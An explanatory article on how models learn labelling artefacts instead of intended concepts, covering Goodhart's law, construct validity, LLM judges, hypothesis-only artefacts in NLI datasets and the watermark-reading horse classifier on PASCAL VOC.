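# Models that learn labelling artefacts instead of the intended concept, from classifiers to LLM judges

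## How a label can come apart from the concept it stands for

In supervised learning, engineers train a model on examples with recorded answers, called labels. For example, a photograph might be labelled "horse" and an online comment "toxic". A label stands in for the intended concept, the property that the people who commissioned the labels wanted to record. Training uses the label, not the concept itself, so if some other feature of the data predicts the label as well as the concept does, a model can learn that feature and score well without learning the concept.

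A labelling artefact is a feature that predicts the label because of how people collected or labelled the data. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a feature, and it fails wherever the feature and the concept do not coincide. Researchers have studied the problem under several names, including "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey by a group in Darmstadt, brings these names under one definition. The problem now also affects large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, because developers use them to grade text, including text from other models.

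### From the concept to the trained model

To teach a model a concept, people write labelling instructions and collect examples. Annotators, who may be people or models, use the instructions to label the examples, and a training procedure then fits the model to those labels.

A label can differ from the intended concept when the labelling instructions use a word that may cover several concepts. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It might count as toxic in an online game, because it insults another player and disrupts play, but it might not if toxicity is defined as hate speech, because it targets no protected group. If the instructions are only "mark toxic messages", annotators have to choose the definition themselves.

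Collecting examples can add further correlations. The Darmstadt survey distinguishes two sources of correlation, using the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so a water background would predict the label even in a perfect sample of the world. A photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label because of how the pictures were sampled. A watermark on photographs of horses misled one well-known classifier in the same way. The pixels alone don't show that either feature is the wrong one to use. If the people who commissioned the labels had wanted to classify habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious.

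Annotators rely on their own ideas of what a word means and on habit. A person who has to grade forty chatbot replies in a morning may judge them by how thorough they look.

At the last stage, the training procedure receives examples and labels but no definition of each class. It searches for a rule that makes few errors on the labels, and it may find a shortcut because the shortcut is easier to learn or because it predicts the labels better in the available data. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the shortcut predicts better when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

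### A thousand replies

A classifier can sometimes predict its labels more accurately by learning something other than the intended concept, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company wants a classifier that recognises good chatbot replies, and its annotators mark 1,000 replies "good" or "poor". Suppose also that we know the true quality of every reply, which no real dataset includes. Replies longer than 100 words count as "long".

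| Reply | Number | Label "good" | Label "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 415 | 415 | 0 |
| Good and short | 85 | 35 | 50 |
| Poor and long | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Poor and short | 415 | 0 | 415 |

Of 1,000 replies, the label matches true quality on 900 and length on 930. Predicting the label from quality therefore gives 100 errors and predicting it from length gives 70, so a training procedure that minimises error selects length. This holds even when the model can use both features. Length and quality agree on 830 replies, and the label matches both on all of them. On the other 170, the label matches length 100 times and quality 70 times, so the rule with the fewest errors uses length alone.

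The engineers now test on held-out replies from the same source, labelled by the same annotators. The length rule scores about 93%. A classifier that judged quality perfectly would score lower, at about 90%. The length rule matches true quality on only 830 replies, or 83%, but in practice nobody has the true quality values to check against.

A more targeted test can also miss the mistake. If the engineers collect only replies on which length and quality disagree, and send them to the same annotators, the length rule still scores 59%, while a rule that tracks quality scores 41%. To catch the mistake, the engineers have to break the link between length and label. They could recruit annotators who check each reply properly, or build a test in which every reply is 150 words long. The length rule would label all of those replies good, so it would score 50% if half of them were poor.

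### Goodhart's law

The length rule is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. The best-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, traces the law to "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart in a volume that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart wrote that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects one, the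 less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates each with a basketball example.

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter.
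- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy, the usual relationship with the goal may no longer hold. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. Aspiring players lie about their height.

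Nobody lies in the example of the thousand replies. The annotators label the replies as well as they can, and training selects the rule that fits their labels. Whether Goodhart's law covers this case depends on how broadly one defines it.

On a broad reading, Goodhart's law applies even when nobody intervenes on the measure or tries to game it. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional and extremal variants of the law need only selection. Their simplest model is M = G + noise, where G is the goal and M the measure. A point with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large positive error, so its M overstates its G. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also counts overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data, as an instance of the law, and uses M = G + noise to work out how much harm to expect. The effect is very weak if the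 noise follows a normal distribution. It becomes strong if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes enormous errors relatively common. In that case, among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G.

Ordinary noise does not describe the length rule well. Let M be a rule's agreement with the labels and G its agreement with true quality. Perfect judgement has M = 90 and G = 100, while length has M = 93 and G = 83. For purely regressional cases, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing the option with the highest proxy value because it is still the best bet. Here, following that advice means choosing length over perfect judgement, which lowers G by 17 points. The closest match in Manheim and Garrabrant is a sub-case they call an ignored additional cause, where the measure depends on both the goal and another factor, in this example length.

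The same post explains why the held-out test did not reveal the problem. Someone who selects with one proxy can get an unbiased estimate from a second if the two proxies' errors are independent. Held-out data normally serve as the second proxy. They can reveal that a model has fit accidents of the training sample, but not that it has learned a habit the annotators carry from one batch to the next, because that habit produces the same errors in both sets.

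The narrow reading of Goodhart's law also has a fair case. Garrabrant's post calls the adversarial variant the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses. No regularity collapses in the example, because the labels match quality on the same 900 replies before and after training. The gap was there from the start, and training exploited it. If the law covers this case, it covers almost every use of an imperfect estimate. "Shortcut" seems a more informative word for a classifier that only sorts a fixed set of examples.

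The relationship between a measure and the concept it stands for can change once a system starts producing examples to satisfy the measure. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, each output receives a numerical score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes what could then happen with length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model can pick up length as a feature, and selecting for high reward then yields longer answers that are no better. This is the causal variant, in which length stops predicting quality in the new answers. It does not require the policy to intend to cheat. If the answers grow far longer than any the annotators saw,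 the extremal variant also occurs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

### Construct validity

Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people use a measure. Psychologists had earlier asked whether a test measures the right thing to begin with. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that it had to distinguish four types of validity. The relevant type here is construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that attribute.

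Messick (1987), in *Validity*, went further and argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires several lines of evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he also objected that the traditional division of validity into types left out the social consequences of using the scores.

In testing theory, a test can fail to capture its construct, the concept it is meant to measure, in two ways. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something outside the construct. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the construct. Labels can have both problems. In the thousand replies, the influence of length on the annotators adds construct-irrelevant variance to the labels. If the annotators also had no time to check facts, the labels under-represent quality, because they leave out accuracy, which is surely part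 of it.

Engineers can correct for length by balancing the data so that long and short replies are labelled "good" equally often, but balancing cannot add information about factual accuracy that the labels never recorded.

### A judge receives its standard as text

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade or compare outputs. The request often includes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, sometimes with weights. Developers use the verdicts to rank systems and as the reward in reinforcement learning, as some have done with medical answers.

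A trained classifier never sees the instructions its annotators read, so it learns their standard only through their labels. An LLM judge is given the standard directly, as a rubric, and needs no labels from the people who wrote it, so it can't pick up the length rule the way the classifier did. But training on web text, and then on human ratings, has already given the judge a working concept of "toxic" or "helpful", and the rubric is added to that.

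In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez measured how much a model's existing concept of toxicity matters when it labels texts. They asked nine LLMs to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then used software to score how close in meaning each explanation was to the official definition in each of six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts did not correlate positively with accuracy.

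Supplying the definition, worked examples or an automatically refined prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors that the models had made on comments when they received only the name of the task. The figure fell to 20.8% for errors where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Adding the official definition alone raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

These figures need careful reading because the study counts any disagreement with the dataset's label as an error. Among the thousand replies, a perfect judge of quality would be marked wrong 100 times, and even a clear definition of quality should not change those answers. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they measure fidelity to each dataset's labelling policy. They repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one known annotator bias, and all nine models still corrected fewer than half of their errors. Bad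 labels are therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though the models may still have been right in some of the cases they did not correct. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may follow a definition more closely.

In another experiment in the study, the team gave the models definitions from other datasets. The results depend less on whether the labels are correct. Under narrow definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, the share of comments the models marked was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. Under the broadest definition, which counted any disruptive behaviour in a game, it was 13 points too high. The definition therefore affected the models' verdicts even when it was the wrong one for the dataset. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so a developer could not have used it to detect the wrong definition.

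## The inference dataset that could be half solved without reading the question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote in 2017 that solving NLI perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

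The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 570,000 labelled pairs. Earlier collections had tens of thousands at most. To reach that size, its makers had crowd workers write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise, the caption of a Flickr photograph, and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label. The SNLI workers therefore wrote text to fit a given label, whereas the annotators in the example of the thousand replies chose labels for finished texts. MultiNLI, a successor from 2018, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and a report on the 9/11 attacks.

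*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the result with one premise from SNLI: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, the worker counted the people and dropped the details: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For neutral, the worker wrote that the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", a motive that the caption neither supports nor rules out. For contradiction, the worker negated the sale: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

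All three labels are correct, but someone who saw only the hypotheses could probably match them to their labels, because "at least" suggests entailment, a stated purpose suggests neutral, and "not" suggests contradiction.

### A classifier that never received the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how often such guessing succeeds with a partial-input test, in which a model trains on only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. A score above chance means that this part contains clues to the label. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, on the hypotheses alone. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test pairs from the same genres as the training data and 52.3%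 on pairs from other genres, compared with about 35% on both for the most common label.

Guessing gets about a third of the labels right, so a score of 67% does not mean that the hypothesis gives away the label in two thirds of the pairs. As a rough correction, suppose the classifier could tell the label of a fraction k of the pairs and was right on 34.3% of the rest. Then k + 0.343(1 − k) = 0.67, so k is about 50%. The same calculation for MultiNLI gives about 29%.

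To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The ratio compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If the three classes are equally common, a word spread evenly over them has a PMI of 0, and a word that occurs in only one class has a PMI of log 3, about 1.1. On raw counts, a word that occurred only five times, all in contradictions, would also score 1.1, perhaps by luck. The team therefore added 100 to every count, which turns counts of 5, 0 and 0 into 105, 100 and 100 and lowers the PMI to nearly 0. A word with 3,000 occurrences, all in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 1.0.

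The words at the top of the lists match the habits in the bamboo example. Entailed hypotheses had general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", where the premise had a dog, a guitar or a beach. Neutral ones had "tall", "sad" and "favorite", which add details the caption neither confirms nor rules out. Contradictions had "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Even the most common of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appeared in only 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's score must come from many small habits combined.

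The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues then asked whether models given both sentences used these cues. They split each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had misclassified. Three of the best NLI models of the time scored 84.7% to 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, with 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard pairs. On MultiNLI's same-genre test set, the best of the three scored 87.6% on easy pairs and 64.1% on hard pairs.

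The team concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this, although it is an imprecise measure. By the rough correction above, about a quarter of the easy pairs were lucky guesses. Pairs with doubtful labels would also tend to end up in the hard set, which would lower any model's score there, even if the model ignored every artefact.

### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten NLI datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, using a neural network instead of fastText. The hypotheses came from different sources across the datasets, so comparing the results gives some evidence of whether writing hypotheses to fit a label caused the artefacts.

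| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Accuracy from hypothesis alone | Accuracy of commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (same genres) | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
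| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified image captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Templates applied to a dataset on semantic roles | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced by a paraphrase | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a name or noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gain on SNLI. However, Poliak and colleagues found no general trend by how the datasets were built, and SPR supports their caution. Nobody wrote SPR's hypotheses to fit a label, yet the network gained 21 points over the most common label without seeing the premise, and even beat the best published result for models that did see it.

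The hypotheses in SPR make claims about the participants in an event, for example that someone or something was sentient. "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true whatever the premise, and "The campaign was sentient" is likely to be false. A model can label these correctly using facts about experts and campaigns. Relying on those facts may defeat the purpose of an inference test, but they would still hold outside the dataset. FN+'s makers, by contrast, produced its non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in words that did not fit, which often broke the grammar. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. On FN+, the network had probably picked up a sign of how the dataset was made.

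Partial-input tests had already exposed similar flaws in other benchmarks. The Story Cloze task gives a four-sentence story and two possible endings, and asks which ending is right. Roy Schwartz and colleagues got the best result of 2017 with a simple classifier that ignored the story and used the writing style of the endings. In 2018, Volkan Cirik and colleagues tested models that pick out the object a phrase describes in an image, and found that they did well without the phrase.

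### Where the habits came from

The SNLI workers may have copied some of their habits from the instructions, which included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors" and left out their number. The sample neutral hypothesis added a purpose by having puppies run "to catch a stick", and the sample contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly tied to entailment in the finished dataset, and that added purposes are common in its neutral hypotheses.

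Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 other language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they found the most common word pattern among the examples in the instructions, then counted how often it appeared in the data workers produced. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected items followed the dominant pattern. In Quoref, a reading test about which words refer to the same person or thing, 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name in much the same words. Workers used that pattern even more often, in 57% of the training questions.

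A pattern can be common in both the instruction examples and the collected questions because it suits the task. Parmar and colleagues checked this for two of the benchmarks by having people write questions from instructions without examples, and the dominant pattern became much rarer. Smaller models had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) of 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on questions without it. For larger models, the gap was 1.4 points.

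This is related to the problem in SNLI but isn't quite the same. A question that begins "How long" does not reveal its answer, but repeating that phrasing makes the benchmark narrower than the task, so a model can do well without handling other phrasings. The SNLI example was worse because it showed workers a different phrasing for each label. However, none of the 14 benchmarks is an NLI dataset, so the evidence that the SNLI example primed workers is mainly the resemblance between the example and the data.

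Individual workers also have their own habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested how much these habits matter in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few dozen to a few hundred people wrote each dataset, and a small number of them wrote most of it. The tests used BERT, a network trained first on large amounts of general text and then on the task.

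When the team added an identifier for the writer to each example, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be chance (p = 0.12). A model without the identifier might still infer the writer from the text. When the team trained BERT to predict the writer, F1 scores for the five most productive writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

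Geva and colleagues then divided the data so that no author appeared in both the training set and the test set. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on groups of five unseen authors was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. On MultiNLI, it was up to 5 points lower for some groups and higher for others. The unseen authors might simply have written harder questions, so the researchers took the most productive authors one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each author's examples from the test set into training. If difficulty were the cause, this should help little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked examples of the author's style. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, where Geva and colleagues attribute most of the differences to difficulty.

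One recommendation is that test sets come from different annotators than training sets. For MultiNLI, this would not remove the artefacts that the partial-input test found. If nearly every worker writes a contradiction by adding "never" or "no", new workers will do the same, and a model that relies on this shortcut will still score well on their examples. The recommended split exposes the habits of individuals, but the habits in SNLI and MultiNLI seem to be ones that most people fall into when they get the same instructions.

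### What a partial-input score can prove

A classifier that receives only the hypothesis has to rely on artefacts, but a model that receives both sentences does not. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that researchers had been too quick to assume that such a model relies on artefacts anyway. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

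Srikanth and Rudinger selected test pairs that simple models had classified correctly, apparently mostly by using artefacts. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. One hypothesis described a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction, and the new premise had her riding the ox in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answer.

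RoBERTa labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI pairs correctly, while a bag-of-words model that also received both sentences got 16% right. RoBERTa must therefore have been using the premise, and Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is only a warning that a full model might be ignoring its context.

Their title overstates the result, though. Seventy-three per cent is well below the 91% that RoBERTa scored on ordinary SNLI pairs. Accuracy was also only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment, compared with between 76% and 90% for the other five possible changes of label. The habit of adding a purpose would mislead a model here. If the caption had mentioned that the woman sells bamboo sticks to feed her children, the hypothesis about providing for her family would follow from it, but it would still look like a typical neutral hypothesis. Some of the new entailments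 may also have been debatable, and with 50 pairs for each kind of change the exact figure is uncertain. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined more tasks and found that full models may still rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

Srikanth and Rudinger cite a 2019 observation by Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and Jordan Boyd-Graber that a low partial-input score does not rule out other artefacts. SNLI contains one that no hypothesis-only model could find, because detecting it requires both sentences. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with only 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs. A model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and it would then wrongly conclude from "the dog chased the man" that the man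 chased the dog.

Later models narrowed the gap that Gururangan and colleagues had found, but did not close it. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested six models on the original hard subset of SNLI. InferSent, an older network trained mainly on the task itself, scored 84.5% on the whole test set and 69.3% on the hard pairs. RoBERTa scored 91.7% and 82.7%. Liu and colleagues also built a stricter hard set of 327 pairs, in which every give-away phrase in the hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this set, and 98.9% on pairs where all the phrases pointed to the right label. By 2020 the strongest models could often label a pair correctly despite misleading artefacts, but they still made far more mistakes on such pairs.

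### When language models write the examples

Many developers now use LLMs instead of crowd workers to write training and test examples, because LLMs are cheaper and faster. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave several LLMs the original SNLI instructions and a third of its training premises. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI's own labels.

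A BERT classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 72% on the human-written pairs, 86% on those by Mistral 7B, 91% on those by Llama 2 and 96% on those by GPT-4. The GPT-4 dataset had the most accurate labels, but it was also the easiest to solve without the premise. More careful annotators could have fixed the labels of the thousand replies, but careful labelling doesn't remove this kind of artefact, because even when every example is labelled correctly, a classifier can still predict the labels from patterns in the hypotheses.

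GPT-4's hypotheses have patterns similar to the workers' but much more regular. It most often contradicted a caption by putting the people in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, which is more than a fifth of them if the training set's roughly 134,000 pairs are evenly divided among the labels. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on other human ones. The LLMs may have learned typical human choices from their training text, possibly including SNLI itself, though their sentences shared few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premises.

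The instructions probably contributed too, since many of the give-away words appear in the prompt. One of them, "couch", was a sign of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses, as it was in the original example about the two dogs. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more. More accurate labelling alone would not solve the problem, because GPT-4 already labelled its examples as reliably as people did.

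### Attempts at repair

One approach is to change how crowdworkers write the examples. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried several new protocols. Hypothesis-only models scored lower on the resulting data than on data collected the usual way, but this may only mean that the new data were of lower quality overall.

Another remedy is to delete the examples that give their labels away. Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create new artefacts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead. Liu and colleagues first removed every training pair containing a phrase that appeared with one label more than 80% of the time, which left about two thirds of the data. The accuracy of a model called ESIM rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on their hard set but fell from 87.6%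 to 86.2% on the full test set. Lowering the threshold to 50% left only 4% of the data, and both scores fell sharply.

Another approach is to keep all the examples and weight them. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) estimated the probability P(y|h) of each pair's label y given only its hypothesis h, and weighted the pair by 1/P(y|h). Suppose that of 1,000 similar hypotheses with "nobody", 950 are labelled contradiction and 25 entailment. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and each entailment a weight of 1/0.025, or 40. Both groups then have a total weight of 1,000, so "nobody" no longer favours either label. The method needs some counterexamples, because no weighting could balance the word if every hypothesis with "nobody" were a contradiction.

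Very large weights magnify errors in the estimated probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues added a smoothing term. With a small amount of smoothing, the gap between easy and hard SNLI pairs shrank from about 20 points to 5. Nearly all of this reduction came from a lower score on the easy pairs, and overall SNLI accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.9%. The model gained about half a point on each of two datasets with other origins, SICK and JOCI.

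The fall on SNLI is hard to interpret. As with the thousand replies, a model that stops using the artefacts should score lower on a test set that shares them. But the weighting may also have made the model worse at valid inferences. "Animal" does follow from "dog", for example, and a method that discounts the word "animal" may discount that inference too.

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, changed what the model is trained to do. Instead of the label, their ideal model would predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, which no one can do from the hypothesis alone. Predicting whole sentences is impractical, so they used Bayes' rule to turn the goal into a difference:

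log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + a term they treat as constant

Training rewards the model for finding the label from both sentences and penalises it to the extent that the hypothesis alone would have been enough. In one version, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and training adjusts that representation to make the classifier fail.

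They first tried this on an artificial task in which a pair counts as entailed if both strings begin with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50%, or chance, on test data without it. With a strong enough penalty, the new method scored 100%. On real data the effect was much smaller. Models trained on SNLI with the new method beat an ordinary one on 9 of 12 other test sets, but by 2 points or less on eight of those nine. On the hard subset of SNLI, where one would hope for an improvement, the score fell by 1.75 points. The team also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same dataset, and such examples might not be available for an unfamiliar dataset.

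Product-of-experts training, which Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer applied to dataset biases in 2019, also begins with a hypothesis-only model. While the main model trains, the procedure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to one, and computes the error from the result. Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 because of the word "nobody". If that label is correct, the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the correct label is entailment, the error is large and the main model has to use the premise to reduce it. Engineers discard the hypothesis-only model at test time.

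*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a small gain on SNLI. The share of pairs on which the main model gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%. The method reduces the weight of any example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not that model is right, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests. An entailment containing "nobody" therefore loses weight too, although it could teach the main model not to rely on that word, and Zhang and colleagues' method would have given it more weight.

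The reported fall in agreement is also difficult to assess. Mathew gives the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The 57.7% figure cannot be for the same test set, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs, which is more than the reported agreement. If the accuracy was 45.8%, the hypothesis-only model was far weaker than fastText had been in 2018 and would have missed most of the artefacts. A perfect NLI model would agree with it only on the 45.8% of pairs it got right, and agreement after ordinary training was only 4 points higher than that. On 150 pairs with negation and many shared words, the new method scored 82.7% against 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

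## The horse classifier that read a watermark

A partial-input test is harder to design for a photograph than for a premise and a hypothesis, because a photograph does not divide as neatly. One classifier sometimes identified horses from the bottom left corner of the picture, a possibility nobody had thought to check.

PASCAL VOC 2007, for years a popular computer vision benchmark, contains 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The older one, a Fisher-vector classifier, summarises small patterns of light and dark in the whole picture and in seven parts of it, then applies a linear rule to the summary. For the other, the team took a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained it further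 on PASCAL VOC pictures.

The benchmark uses average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that don't. The network scored 72.1 over all 20 classes and the other classifier scored 60.0, but on horses they scored almost the same, at 81.6 and 80.5.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made saliency maps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher-vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner of some pictures, where there was a photographer's copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a program had collected the pictures from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried such watermarks.

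The labels on these pictures were correct, but the tag predicted "horse" in both the training and test pictures because all of them came from Flickr. The tags went unnoticed for almost a decade.

The team edited pictures to check what the maps suggested. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests used individual pictures, so they show that the tag could determine the label, but not how often it did.

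The tag was on one horse picture in five, so it cannot by itself explain a score of 80. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on hurdles and similar surroundings. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag because PASCAL VOC is small and because the classifier keeps separate numbers for separate parts of the picture, which makes it easy to put a large weight on one corner. They suggest that the network didn't rely on the tag because it had already learned about related animals, such as zebras, from ImageNet. This explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the cause.

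### How to make a saliency map

The simplest maps use gradients. If S is the classifier's score for "horse" and x is one pixel, the gradient ∂S/∂x measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. A gradient map shows the size of this number for every pixel.

A gradient map shows where a small change to the image would most change a model's score, which is different from showing how much each part of the image contributed to the score. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this difference in a network that played Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because moving the ball there would have changed the output most.

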